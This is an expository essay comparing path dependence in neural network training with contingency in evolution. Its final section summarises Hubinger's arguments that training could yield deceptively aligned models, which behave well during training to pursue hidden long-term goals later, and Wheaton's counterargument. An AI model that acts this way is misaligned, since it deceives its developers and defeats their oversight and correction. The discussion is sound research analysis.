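In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) found a mechanism that doesn't require a falling learning rate. Deep linear networks have several layers but no non-linear operations, which makes their learning simple enough to describe with equations. The researchers gave such a network two pathways from input to output, like two eyes, and summed the pathways' outputs.

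Suppose the network has to learn some feature of the data to a total strength S, and the pathways currently contribute a and b. If each pathway has D layers and all the layers in a pathway are equally strong, the equations reduce to

da/dt ∝ a^(2 − 2/D) × (S − a − b)

for the first pathway, and the same with a and b exchanged for the second. With one layer, the exponent is zero and both pathways learn equally fast. With two layers, a pathway that is ten times stronger learns ten times faster, and with four layers about 32 times faster (10^1.5). A head start therefore matters more in a deeper network. The factor S − a − b is the remaining error. Once one pathway has learned the whole feature, this factor is zero and the other pathway has nothing left to learn from.

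In a simulation with four layers per pathway, Kleinman and colleagues blocked pathway B for the first 150 epochs. Pathway A learned every feature, and B learned none, even after the block ended. A block in the middle of training affected only the features the network had not yet learned, and a late block had no effect. The team then repeated the early block but permanently removed one feature from pathway A. B learned that feature once the block ended.

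So pathway B could still learn. It failed to learn the other features because A already supplied them, much as disabling *lacI* no longer helped some of the bacteria that evolved on lactose. The whole network still gave the right outputs, so this simulation explains a lasting difference in structure but not a loss of accuracy.

A second model does explain a loss of accuracy. In this model, a linear network trains on one table, then fills in the missing entries of another. The earlier training reduced accuracy when the features it produced fit the visible entries of the new table but predicted the missing ones badly. Here too, the effect was stronger in deeper networks.

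### Raising the learning rate again

In the main blur experiment, the learning rate fell by 3 percent after every epoch, including the blurred ones. After 100 blurred epochs, it was about 5 percent (0.97¹⁰⁰) of its starting value. A network that then trained on clear images for 160 epochs learned from them in steps about one-twentieth as large as those of a network trained on clear images from the start.

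Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with an 18-layer classifier and found the same loss of accuracy. Resetting the learning rate to its starting value when training switched to clear images restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. Higher new rates led to better recovery, while a rate below the original schedule's lowered accuracy further.

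Achille and colleagues had considered this objection. They found a critical period even when they kept the learning rate constant, and concluded that a falling rate could not explain it. But the constant rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the starting rate in their main experiment, and may have been too low throughout to undo what the network had learned from the blur.

But the learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because it fell just as far during training on upside-down images, and those networks recovered. Most likely, training on blurred images gave the networks features that were unsuited to clear images and that small steps could not replace. The early features influenced later learning, but most of their effect was reversible.

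When Pawlak corrupted the images in only some classes, the finished network often mistook objects from the clean classes for objects from the corrupted ones. Raising the learning rate was less effective against these errors than against other damage, and they are easy to miss because overall accuracy can stay high.

Even with clean data, networks that start on a small part of a dataset often end up less accurate than networks that train on all of it from the beginning. In Pawlak's experiments, starting with only 1,000 images reduced accuracy more than blur did, but resetting the learning rate fully restored the accuracy lost from the small start.

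*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes primacy bias from loss of plasticity. The paper uses "primacy bias" for cases where early data make a network generalize worse on later tasks, even if it can still fit the new training data. A network loses plasticity when it becomes less able to reduce its loss on the training data.

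Both problems can get worse as a network's weights grow. In many networks, multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged, because other operations rescale it. A step of a given size then has less effect when the weights are large. For plain gradient descent, the effective learning rate is

η / ‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖ measures the overall size of the weights. If the weights triple in size, the effective rate falls to a ninth of its earlier value, even if the engineers never change η. Keeping the learning rate constant is therefore not enough to rule out steps that are too small.

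Lyle and colleagues trained image classifiers on 10, 50 or 100 percent of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on all of it for another 70. When they prevented the weights from growing and raised the learning rate again for the second stage, the networks reached the same final accuracy regardless of how much data they had started with. Raising the rate while letting the weights grow was less effective. The rate has to come down again afterwards because fine adjustments require small steps. High rates also sometimes made training unstable in networks that learned to play video games.

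Research on language gives mixed evidence for critical periods. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes experiments that suppressed a behavior early in a language model's training. The model learned the behavior as soon as the suppression stopped, so there was no critical period. In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) introduced a second language at different times in the training of speech models. People generally find a second language harder to learn the later they start, but models that started later tended to be better at distinguishing its sounds.

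*Lost but not erased* (2026) reports that speech models keep hidden traces of an early language after training on it stops, even when they have no measurable skill left in it. Similar traces persist in people adopted from another country as children. The models' capacity to change stayed constant, so the order of training was enough to produce the effect.

### Two tasks in opposite orders

In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of networks that started with the same weights but learned two tasks in opposite orders. One network trained to recognize the digits 0 to 4 for ten epochs and then 5 to 9 for ten more, while the other started with 5 to 9. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same order.

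Mutlu compared the networks' internal activity with CKA, the measure of similarity between representations, at two layers:

H = 1 − (CKA₁ + CKA₂)/2.

A score of zero means perfect agreement. Within 10,000 updates of the shared training, 16 of the 20 pairs had reached at least 97 percent accuracy with a gap of at most 0.2 percentage points. At that stage, H still averaged 0.139, and the two networks in a pair disagreed on about 3.1 percent of test images.

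Five pairs continued for 50,000 updates, about 128 passes through the data. Their average accuracy gap was then 0.18 points, but H was 0.190, compared with 0.153 after 10,000 updates. Five pairs are too few to establish that H really rises, but it showed no sign of falling towards zero. Pairs that learned upright and rotated versions of the same ten digits, instead of different digits, gave similar results.

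The difference clearly lasted, but it may have had little to do with task order. Kwok and colleagues found that almost any disturbance at the start of training can produce a different network. Mutlu reports no comparison pairs that learned the tasks in the same order with the data shuffled differently. Such pairs might also have scored around 0.14.

Another of Mutlu's tests gives better evidence that the order itself mattered. Mutlu froze the networks after 10,000 shared updates and trained a new final layer on each. With 50 labelled examples per digit, the networks that had learned 0 to 4 first scored about half a percentage point higher on average, and scored higher in 15 of the 20 pairs. Random divergence would not favour one order. With 500 examples per digit, the advantage shrank to 0.09 points, so the two networks in a pair contained nearly the same information about the digits.

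Mutlu also tested whether reduced plasticity helped to preserve the difference. The networks used ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. If a unit's input is negative for every image, small changes to its weights don't affect the loss, so gradient descent cannot make the unit active again. Mutlu compared these units with leaky units, which still respond slightly to negative inputs, at the same learning rate. After 50,000 updates, H was 0.115 with leaky units and 0.155 with ordinary ones. H was lower with leaky units in all five pairs, but the evidence is weak with so few pairs (p = 0.097), and most of the difference between the networks remained.

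All of these results come from small networks trained on images of digits. Mutlu also used no penalty on large weights. In Das and colleagues' experiments, such a penalty helped erase the effect of the initialization's scale, so the difference might fade under a more typical training recipe.

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions of Representation Change in Continual Learning*, separated the effect of an early task more clearly from chance variation in a single run. Starting from pretrained image models, they trained pairs of networks on the same first task, then on different second tasks, and finally on identical data. They used six pairs to calculate the main directions in which each second task had changed the networks' internal activity. In six other pairs, while training on the identical data, each network changed more along the directions associated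 with its own second task than along those associated with the other network's. This held on average for all four models on both datasets.

In a related experiment, the team penalized changes along directions that early training had established, and the networks learned a new task more slowly than when a comparable penalty applied to random directions. This is good evidence that later learning depends on early learning, but it isn't evidence that early structure becomes fixed, because the networks kept changing along those directions.

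### Data order in language models

Developers often train language models first on general text and later on more specialised material, such as code and mathematics. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, examined whether the early material makes the later material harder to learn. They define the primacy sensitivity of a model with N weights as

Δ(N) = lim (t → ∞) [ℓ(other first, t) − ℓ(target first, t)].

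Here ℓ is the loss or error on the target data after t steps. One model trains first on the target data and the other on something else. Both then go through the same second stage, which is mostly target data. A positive value means the model that began with other data is still worse on the target. In practice, the researchers trained until performance on the target stopped improving.

The first experiment used small image classifiers trained in two stages. Some began with correctly labelled images and others with randomly labelled ones. In the second stage, three out of four updates used correct labels. Narrow networks that began with random labels ended up much less accurate than those that began with correct labels, but the gap shrank sharply with width and nearly vanished in the widest networks. Narrow networks were large enough for the task, since they did well when they began with correct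 labels.

Harwani and Zheng suggest that a wide network can learn a new task with units it hardly used for the old one, while a narrow network has to convert units it is already using. Wider networks generally reused fewer of the units that had been most active in the first stage, but this pattern was less clear when the researchers counted only the most active of these. The learning rate was constant, so a falling schedule cannot explain the results, but the experiment does not separate dependence on early structure from a general loss of plasticity.

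The researchers then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. The first half of training used English, code, mathematics, German or Finnish. The second half was three-quarters English for every model. Models that began with anything other than English had a higher English loss at all three sizes. The gap may have persisted because the researchers gave larger models more data, so even the largest had little spare capacity.

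The models in this comparison differed in how much English they saw as well as when they saw it. English made up 87.5 percent of the training for models that began with it and 37.5 percent for the others. Harwani and Zheng consider each stage long enough for the models to largely converge, which would make the difference in amount matter less. Still, part of the gap could come from the other models having seen less English.

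The same uncertainty affects the proposed remedy, Exposure Therapy. At every step, there is a 30 percent chance that a batch from a fixed sample of the English data replaces the scheduled batch. This lowered the English loss in every combination tested at 1 billion weights, and it also lowered the combined loss on English and the other material. But it raised the share of English in training from 37.5 to about 56 percent. Because the combined test was half English, this more even mixture might have helped no matter when the models saw it.

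Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained Pythia models on the same 300 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted by one of three scores: the age at which people typically learn the words, how common the words are, or how varied the verbs are. For the smallest models, with 14 million weights, they used a statistical model to divide training into five phases. These models went through the phases in the same sequence under every data order, but the time they spent in each phase differed.

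The order of the data had a clearer effect on stability. Elgaar and Amiri measured the gradient noise scale, which is the variance of the gradient between batches divided by the squared size of the average gradient. Shuffled data tended to produce noisier gradients in models with up to 70 million weights. In models with up to 160 million weights, shuffled data also led to a distortion of the output layer late in training, which sorted data largely prevented. These differences were small at 410 million weights.

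Some individual skills changed too. Sorting by verb variety improved accuracy on one type of question grammar by about 9 percentage points on average, while sorting by word frequency reduced accuracy on certain phrases about quantity by about 14. Reversing the verb curriculum removed much of its accuracy advantage. These results show that order matters, but they don't show that early training has a lasting effect, because a curriculum also changes what a model sees last, and sorting changed when the models saw code and other kinds of text.

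The clearest evidence about timing comes from *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026). The study gave small language models an exercise that contained no language. The model reads instructions to put symbols on a stack or take off the top one, then must list the symbols that remain. The exercise made up about 1 percent of the pretraining data. The researchers placed it before the language training, a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, or at the end.

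Afterwards, the researchers fine-tuned the models to answer questions that require several linked facts. The exercise helped most when it came before language training, less when it interrupted that training, and not at all when it came after, even with the best learning rate they tried. On one set of questions, doing the exercise first raised the score of a model with 135 million weights by 3.9 points. The advantage appeared at every checkpoint they tested during 2.7 billion tokens of language training, although the models were no better at predicting ordinary text.

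The benefit depended on what the models had learned from the exercise. A version in which the oldest symbol leaves first, as in a queue, did not help. In a separate test without language training, the researchers shuffled the weights after the stack exercise. This kept the weights' sizes but destroyed their arrangement, and most of the benefit disappeared. The language training therefore seems to have built on a particular early structure. Late exercises may also have disrupted what the models already knew, since they made the models less accurate on an artificial reasoning task than models with no exercise, but that would not explain why the early benefit lasted.

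### Whether later features depend on earlier ones

Early structure can matter even though most progress towards the final weights comes later. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, measured how much each training example reduced the squared distance to a Pythia model's final weights. In a model with 1.4 billion weights, the average contribution was largest around step 40,000 of 143,000. This peak doesn't establish when the outcome became fixed, because a small early movement could determine where later, larger ones lead.

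Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, came closest to testing for entrenchment in language models. They examined two Pythia models at seven points in training, using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break down a model's internal activity into features. They treated features at successive points as the same if they responded to similar tokens. About 50 features in each model persisted through most of training. Of these, 73 percent in the smaller model and 59 percent in the larger one were already present after 1,000 steps, less than 1 percent of the way through training.

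The persistent features were important to the finished models. Removing all 51 of them from the smaller model raised its loss by 0.90. Removing a similar number of less persistent features that were also active in many contexts raised it by 0.57, although the uncertainty ranges of these two estimates overlap. In the larger model, the increases differed much more clearly, at 0.52 and 0.14. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found a related effect in controlled experiments. Networks tended to represent the features they learned earlier more strongly, even when later features were just as important to the output.

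Stecher and colleagues could link 64 percent of the features active at the end of training in the smaller model, and 53 percent in the larger one, to the persistent features. But a link means only that two features respond to overlapping sets of tokens, so it doesn't show that one helped the other form. Removing a feature from a finished model doesn't show this either, because a feature can be important even if no other feature needed it to form.

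The persistent features kept responding to much the same tokens, but the activity patterns that represented them changed greatly after step 1,000. When the researchers put the old patterns back into the smaller finished model, its loss rose by 0.96, about as much as when they removed the features completely. Any later layers that used these features must have adjusted as the patterns changed, which gradient descent allows.

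It is also unclear how much of this early structure is accidental. About a third of the persistent features were already weakly active in the untrained networks, so the random initialization may have helped determine which ones developed. But the most important features marked low-level boundaries in the text, and almost any language model might need something similar. To test for entrenchment directly, researchers would have to suppress some of these features early in training, across several random seeds, and see which later features failed to form. They would also have to keep the effective learning rate high enough for the models to find replacements.

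## What can be undone in evolution and in training

The importance of an early accident depends partly on whether later changes can undo it. "Undoing" can mean three different things:

- **Restoring a saved state:** going back to a stored copy, such as a checkpoint or a frozen sample of bacteria.
- **Returning to the old form:** continuing the process under the old conditions until the old structure reappears.
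- **Regaining the old function:** performing as well as before, but by different means.

Whales, for example, live in the sea again, as their fish ancestors did, but they have not regained the form of a fish and still breathe with lungs.

### Dollo's law

In the 1890s the Belgian palaeontologist Louis Dollo proposed that an organism cannot return to a state its ancestors passed through. Forni, Fusco and colleagues (2026), in *Loss, persistence and reversal of phenotypic traits*, point out that Dollo's original wording allows a lost trait to reappear as long as it doesn't fully replicate the old one. Many biologists now count any reappearance as a violation of his principle.

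The usual argument for the law is that many mutations are unlikely to all reverse. Evolution can reverse a single mutation, as it did with the colour mutation in the LTEE, but a complex trait depends on many. If 20 mutations each had a 50 percent chance of reversing, the chance that all of them would reverse is about one in a million (0.5²⁰). By this argument, a return to the old form becomes less likely the more changes it requires, but never impossible.

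Evolution often doesn't have to reverse every change separately, although that calculation assumes it does. Forni and colleagues describe many traits that seem to have disappeared and come back. The Eurasian lynx has a second lower molar that no other cat has, some stick insects have regained wings, and a group of frogs regained teeth in the lower jaw after about 200 million years. Most of this evidence comes from using family trees to infer the traits of ancestors, which can go wrong if, for instance, winged species split into new species more often than wingless ones. The stick insects' wings are among the cases that have held up under newer methods.

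Lost traits can return because other traits often still depend on the same genes. The frogs had kept the teeth in their upper jaws, and snakes have kept many of the genes for legs because those genes also help form their genitals. Entrenchment can therefore make a lost part easier to recover, since selection preserves whatever other parts depend on. But genes with no other use decay. Researchers can make chicken embryos begin to form teeth, but the teeth have no enamel or dentine because birds' genes for making them have degenerated. In simulations, the chance of reactivating a long unused gene falls sharply after about a million years, while pieces of DNA shorter than 100 letters can still be restored after tens of millions.

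Occasional use also keeps genes working. The larvae of parasitoid wasps feed on other insects, and at least one species switches on its ability to make fat when its host contains little. Biologists had thought that the ancestor of these wasps lost this ability more than 200 million years ago.

### The receptor that could not go back

In *An epistatic ratchet constrains the direction of glucocorticoid receptor evolution*, Bridgham, Ortlund and Thornton (2009) directly tested reversal on the cortisol receptor that Harms and Thornton later studied. Over about 40 million years, the receptor had acquired 37 amino acid changes, including the five that made it specific to cortisol and the two permissive changes.

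When the team restored the ancestral amino acids at all seven positions, the receptor did not respond to any hormone, even at very high doses. Reversing only the two changes with the largest effect also disabled it. The same amino acids had worked in the ancestor, so something else in the protein must have changed since then.

To find out which other changes had to be reversed, the researchers looked at living receptors that still have the old function. At six of the other 30 positions, all or all but one of these receptors had kept the ancestral amino acid. The team then used X-rays to determine the later receptor's structure and found that five of the six positions were in or next to a part of the protein that had moved when it became specific to cortisol. Some of the newer amino acids there were too long to fit if that part moved back, and others no longer held the old structure together.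 Reversing these five changes as well restored the response to all three hormones tested, though the receptor was slightly less sensitive than its ancestor.

The old function could therefore be recovered, but selection for it would be very unlikely to restore it. The five later changes would have to be reversed first, and reversing them does not improve the old function while the other changes remain. In most of the combinations tested, reversing them made the receptor worse. The five changes were probably neutral or slightly beneficial when they first occurred, so their effects at the time would not have shown that they would make the old function hard to recover.

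The researchers tested only the direct route back. In a letter published in full in Zimmer's *The Blind Locksmith Continued* (2009), Thornton stressed that a return was unlikely but not impossible, because some sequences of changes pass only through harmless steps and drift could carry a protein along them. Thornton added that the experiment did not address whether the receptor could regain its old function through different mutations. Bridgham, Keay and colleagues (2014), in *Vestigialization of an Allosteric Switch*, found the same kind of obstacle in a related mollusc receptor. Reversing the mutations behind its new function did not restore the old one, again because of later mutations.

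In a laboratory experiment, an enzyme regained its original function without returning to its original sequence. *Reverse evolution leads to genotypic incompatibility despite functional and active site convergence* describes how researchers selected the enzyme for a new chemical activity, during which it acquired 26 mutations, and then selected it for the original activity. The original activity returned, but only five of the 26 mutations reversed. Nine new mutations arose, seven of them at positions that had not changed before. The final enzyme therefore differed from the original at 26 − 5 + 7 = 28 positions, two more than before the second round of selection.

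### Fruit flies in their old environment

Whole populations can return to an ancestral state more easily if they still contain the old gene variants. Teotónio and Rose selected fruit flies for 100 generations or more, some for surviving starvation and others for reproducing early, midway or late in life. They then put the populations back in the ancestral conditions for 50 generations. *History matters* (Genome Biology, 2000) reports that some traits returned completely to their ancestral values, others stopped partway, and some did not change. Results from hybrid populations suggested that a lack of genetic diversity did not prevent the other traits from returning fully.

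In *Experimental evolution reveals natural selection on standing genetic variation*, Teotónio, Chelo and colleagues (2009) found that the fly populations were again as well adapted to the old conditions as their ancestors, but the frequencies of their gene variants had moved only part of the way back. Because the populations had not lost genetic diversity overall, selection could make old variants common again without waiting for new mutations, whereas the cortisol receptor's lineage would have needed new mutations at specific positions.

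Similar reversals happen outside the laboratory. Water fleas in one lake evolved resistance to toxic bacteria when pollution made the bacteria abundant. The lake later became cleaner. Researchers revived water fleas from the 1980s and the 2000s, and *Reversed evolution of grazer resistance to cyanobacteria* reports that every older animal was more resistant than any of the newer ones. Resistance fell too far and too fast for drift to explain, so selection had probably acted against it once it was no longer useful.

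### Why networks forget

A neural network can lose an old skill much faster than a species loses a trait. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting in networks, and it happens because each training step reduces the loss on the current data by changing weights that old tasks usually depend on too.

Suppose a network with two weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It has learned to output 1 for the input (1, 1), using weights of 0.5 and 0.5. It then trains only on a new example, where the input (1, 0) should give 0. Gradient descent lowers w₁ to zero but does not change w₂, because the second input is zero. The output for the old example therefore falls from 1 to 0.5. Weights of 0 and 1 would fit both examples, but training on the new one alone does not reach them.

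In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), a language model learned facts about one set of invented people and then about another. Within 150 steps of training on the second set, its accuracy on the first fell from nearly 100 percent to around 10 percent. To check whether the facts were lost, the researchers briefly retrained the model on half of the old data and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on that other half was nearly 100 percent if they retrained during those 150 steps, and 96 percent if they waited until the end of the second task. The model could not have inferred one half of the invented facts from the other, so most of the knowledge must have survived.

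### Forgotten facts that come back

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that a language model can recover forgotten facts without being retrained on them. They trained a small model on facts about two sets of invented people, A and B. For each kind of fact, such as home town, the answers for people in A came from one half of the list of possible answers, and the answers for people in B came from the other half. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half.

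Recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. As the model learned them, recall of A partly recovered, although A never appeared again, and then slowly and permanently declined. When the new answers came from both halves of the list, recall of both old sets declined steadily.

The collapse happened because fine-tuning raised the scores of all the answers in B's half, whatever the question. Suppose the right answer to a question about A scores 5, its closest rival in the same half scores 3, and the best answer in B's half scores 1. If fine-tuning adds 6 to every answer in B's half, that last answer rises to 7 and the model wrongly chooses it. Subtracting the 6 puts the right answer on top again, because it still outscores its old rival. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in scores from the real model's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the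 slow decline remained. The decline came from changes specific to each fact, which no single correction can remove.

The recovery seems to depend on normalization, an operation that keeps the overall size of the network's internal activity fixed. Because that size is fixed, a large change shared by all facts leaves less room for information about individual facts. This helps at first, while the model's predictions about the new people are wrong. Once the model starts to distinguish between them, the shared change interferes with its predictions, and training reduces it. A simpler model without normalization never recovered the old facts.

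Palit and colleagues also fine-tuned OLMo 2, a pretrained model with about a billion weights, and tracked its recall of real-world facts it had already learned. Fine-tuning on facts about invented people caused the same collapse, recovery and slow decline. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall of the old facts did not recover. The researchers suggest that this is because the type of product helps predict the type of manufacturer, so the shared change stays useful. Removing the largest single component of the update to each weight matrix still brought back most of the old facts, though the model lost some of the new ones. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect. They tested only one pretrained model, and the two kinds of new facts differed in other ways, so the explanation for the missing recovery is less certain than the finding that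 the old facts had survived.

### Relearning and drifting back

A network can also keep traces of a behaviour it no longer shows. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned language models on positive film reviews and then on negative ones, until the models wrote positive text about as often as they had originally. They then trained the models on positive reviews again. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models became positive the second time, although they all began the final stage with nearly the same score.

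Huang and colleagues also checked how well the models predicted the original positive reviews once their behaviour had returned to normal. In one run, the average log-probability per token was −3.000 before any training on reviews. At the later check, it was −2.893 if the first stage had lasted 128 steps and −2.874 if it had lasted 1,024. The longer first stage therefore left the model assigning about 13 percent more probability per token than at the start (e^0.126 ≈ 1.13). Some of this gain may come from general practice with film reviews, which the negative reviews also provided. The faster relearning is better evidence of a specific trace of the positive reviews, because general familiarity with reviews would not obviously make a model become positive more quickly.

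Other experiments suggest that fine-tuned models tend to drift back towards their pretrained behaviour. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity. They saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning, then trained later checkpoints on text written by earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on text written by later ones. The loss was lower when later checkpoints were trained on earlier ones' text in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. The difference varied a lot, from 0.167 against 0.235 in one comparison to 0.1719 against 0.1721 in another. The result could also arise if the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable text.

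In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples and then on far fewer negative ones. The models trained on the most positive examples lost the effects of that training fastest at first, and the decline slowed as they approached their pretrained behaviour. The initial drop was faster in larger models and in those with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the difference in size between the pretraining and fine-tuning datasets. In their theory, a small disturbance affects what a model learned from each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If pretraining used a thousand times as much data as fine-tuning, the effects of fine-tuning would weaken about a thousand times faster than those of pretraining.

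Negative examples directly oppose positive ones, however, so a model that loses a positive style after training on them is not clearly drifting back. Training on unrelated material is a fairer test. Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on general instructions also weakened a behaviour that models had learned earlier, and did so faster when the earlier examples had been less varied. But their log-probability measurements suggest that the return was incomplete. Like the fruit flies, the models regained their old level on the tested trait but still differed in ways that the trait did not show.

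Engineers can also partly control forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) attributes it to changes in how a model handles its pretraining data, and reports that penalizing those changes during fine-tuning greatly reduces forgetting. The model can generate the text needed for this penalty itself, but it must have enough spare capacity to learn the new material as well. Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million weights. The method loosely resembles what happens in the wasps, whose occasional need to make fat keeps the genes for it working.

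### Saved copies and their cost

Only restoring a saved copy undoes every change. A checkpoint that includes the training program's running averages restores a network exactly. For a model with a billion weights, it takes only about 12 gigabytes, assuming two running averages per weight and four bytes per number. Restoring it discards everything the network learned after the checkpoint. Restarting an LTEE population from its latest frozen sample similarly discards up to 500 generations, or about 75 days of evolution. The sample also contains only some of the population's cells, so it may lack rare mutants.

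Natural lineages have no saved copy from which a whole earlier population could be restored. Dormant eggs, such as those of water fleas, can preserve some individuals for decades, and a related species may preserve a gene that a lineage has lost. Some yeasts lost the genes for digesting the sugar galactose and acquired them again from other species tens of millions of years later.

Without a saved copy, evolution can return to an old form within tens of generations if the old variants are still present, but a return becomes very unlikely once later mutations depend on the new form. Regaining the old function is easier because different sets of mutations can produce it, although the organism must still be able to compete after each step. A network can regain an old function in far less time than its original training took if engineers have suitable data and update the weights in large enough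 steps. For example, a higher learning rate repaired most of the damage from training on blurred images. Retraining would almost never restore the old weights, because so many other settings perform equally well.

Engineers often want to remove one effect of early training and keep everything the network has learned since, but no checkpoint contains that combination. They can retrain from a point before the effect appeared, which means repeating all the later training, or they can train the finished network further and risk leaving a trace of the effect that ordinary behavioural tests do not detect.

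## What contingency does to arguments from selection to structure

People often infer what a system contains from how it came about. Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Selection or training favoured good performance, and the system now performs well.
2. Good performance requires structure S.
3. The system therefore contains S.

Contingency does not weaken this argument if good performance requires S, because every history that ends in good performance then also ends with S. For example, any bacterium that feeds on citrate must have some way of getting citrate into the cell, and biologists can be sure of this without knowing which mutations it has.

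The argument fails when other structures would work just as well. For instance, the bacteria that evolved on lactose needed a shorter delay before growth, but some got it without disabling *lacI*.

Suppose each run of a process produces one of several structures. Let r(S) be the share of runs that produce S, and g(S) the chance that a system with S performs well. Among the systems that perform well, the share with S is

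r(S) g(S) ÷ Σ r(T) g(T),

where the sum covers every structure T, including S. If only S allows good performance, all the other terms are zero and the share is 1, even if S is rare. If every structure works equally well, g cancels and the share is simply r(S). The system's good performance is then no evidence about which structure it has.

Even so, r(S) may be close to 1. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, gives the example of a network that learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. It could sort them perfectly by colour or by shape, but in practice networks always learn colour. Nearly every run therefore produces a colour detector, even though good performance doesn't require one. The cause is an inductive bias, a tendency of the training method to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. When several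 structures perform equally well, the inference needs evidence about the process itself, such as the results of many replays.

### Selection theorems

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth uses the term "selection theorem" for a result about what kinds of agent a selection process will favour across a broad class of environments. The process could be natural selection, training or market competition. He is mainly interested in an agent's structure, such as whether it has goals and a model of the world, and how these fit together. Such a theorem would prove the premise that good performance requires S, so it would also apply to systems nobody has examined.

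A result about betting, the Kelly criterion, shows how this can work. Suppose a gambler repeatedly stakes a fraction f of their money on a bet that doubles the stake with probability 0.6 and loses it otherwise. The logarithm of their wealth grows on average by

0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

per bet. This is largest at f = 0.2, where it is 0.020. At f = 0.5 it is −0.034, so a gambler who always stakes half will almost certainly lose nearly everything in the end. After enough bets, someone who stakes 20 percent will almost certainly be richer than someone who stakes any other fixed fraction, whatever the order of wins and losses.

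The result shows how successful gamblers bet, but not how they decide. One might calculate the best stake, another follow a rule of thumb, and a third copy a neighbour. All three would do equally well until the odds changed. A theorem about behaviour therefore supports a conclusion about internal structure only if no other structure could produce the same behaviour.

Many such theorems also describe the best possible agent, but evolution and training often stop before reaching it. Novozhilov and colleagues found that the genetic code is about halfway up its local peak. To hold despite contingency, a selection theorem has to cover every design that the process could reach and that is good enough to persist.

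### Two arguments about deceptive models

Hubinger discusses deceptive alignment, a case in which equal performance would matter a great deal. A deceptively aligned model behaves as its developers want during training because doing so helps it pursue some other goal later. Deceptive alignment is narrower than dishonesty, which also includes a language model that, without any such plan, copies a common programming mistake when it could write the correct code. A deceptively aligned model and one that really shares its developers' goals would behave identically in training, so developers could not distinguish them by their training performance.

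Hubinger assumes that training will eventually be so demanding that only a model which fully understands what its developers want can do well. He then argues separately for high and low path dependence. With high path dependence, the outcome depends on which changes improve performance most at each stage:

1. Early in training, the model acquires proxies, which are rough goals that usually go along with reward. If the coin in a game is always at the right-hand end, for instance, the model may learn to go right instead of learning to get the coin.
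2. The model's understanding of the world improves too. Perfecting the proxies soon brings diminishing returns, so the model comes to understand the training process while its proxies are still imperfect.
3. Performance would now improve if the model acted on what it knows about its developers' wishes. Correcting every proxy would take many small steps. The model could instead adopt the goal of doing whatever its developers want, but it would have to identify their wishes exactly. Hubinger compares this to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which may not be its mother.
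4. Turning a proxy into a long-term goal is a simpler change. A model that wants coins forever, and knows that training can alter it, has a reason to do whatever training rewards for now. Its performance immediately becomes as good as its understanding allows.
5. From then on, the content of the goal makes no difference to performance, so gradient descent does not correct it.

The goal would then be a leftover from early training, somewhat like a frozen accident such as the genetic code. But the genetic code persists because changing it does harm, while this goal would persist because changing it doesn't affect performance. Hubinger notes that regularization, such as a penalty on large weights, could still alter the goal. On this argument, the model's particular goal is contingent, but most runs would produce a deceptive model of some kind.

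With low path dependence, nearly every route leads to the same kind of model, and the argument is about which kind that is:

1. Training favours simple solutions, meaning those that take little information to specify in the weights.
2. Any model that performs well needs a good understanding of the world and an ability to plan. Deceptive and honest models therefore differ mainly in how much information their goals require.
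3. What developers want is complicated, so it takes a lot of information to specify it, or even to specify exactly where in the model's knowledge to find it. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one.
4. The simplest model that performs well is therefore deceptive.

As an invented example, suppose the developers' goal takes 30 bits to specify and the simplest deceptive goal takes 10. If each extra bit halves the chance of a solution, training favours the deceptive goal by 2²⁰, or about a million to one. Hubinger says it is unclear whether the real gap is nearer 10 bits or 10,000. He grants that deceptive models would be slower, since they have to work out that they should act as if they shared the developers' goal. But he doubts that favouring fast models would help much, because the smallest networks that can fit their training data tend to generalize badly.

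Hubinger's evidence for high path dependence includes BERT models that learned different strategies from the same data. For low path dependence, he cites networks that suddenly learn an arithmetic task perfectly after a long delay, regardless of what happened earlier in training. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because networks that learn modular addition perfectly still differ in which circles they use. He also cites research finding that gradient descent reaches particular solutions about as often as randomly sampling weights and keeping only the samples that perform well. In 2022 he leaned slightly towards low path dependence, and thought deception was the more likely outcome either way.

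In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton argues that deceptive alignment requires four properties, one of which is that the model pursues goals at all, and puts its probability below 1 percent. An outcome that requires several conditions can easily be improbable. If each of the four properties had a 30 percent chance given the ones before it, all four would occur together less than 1 percent of the time.

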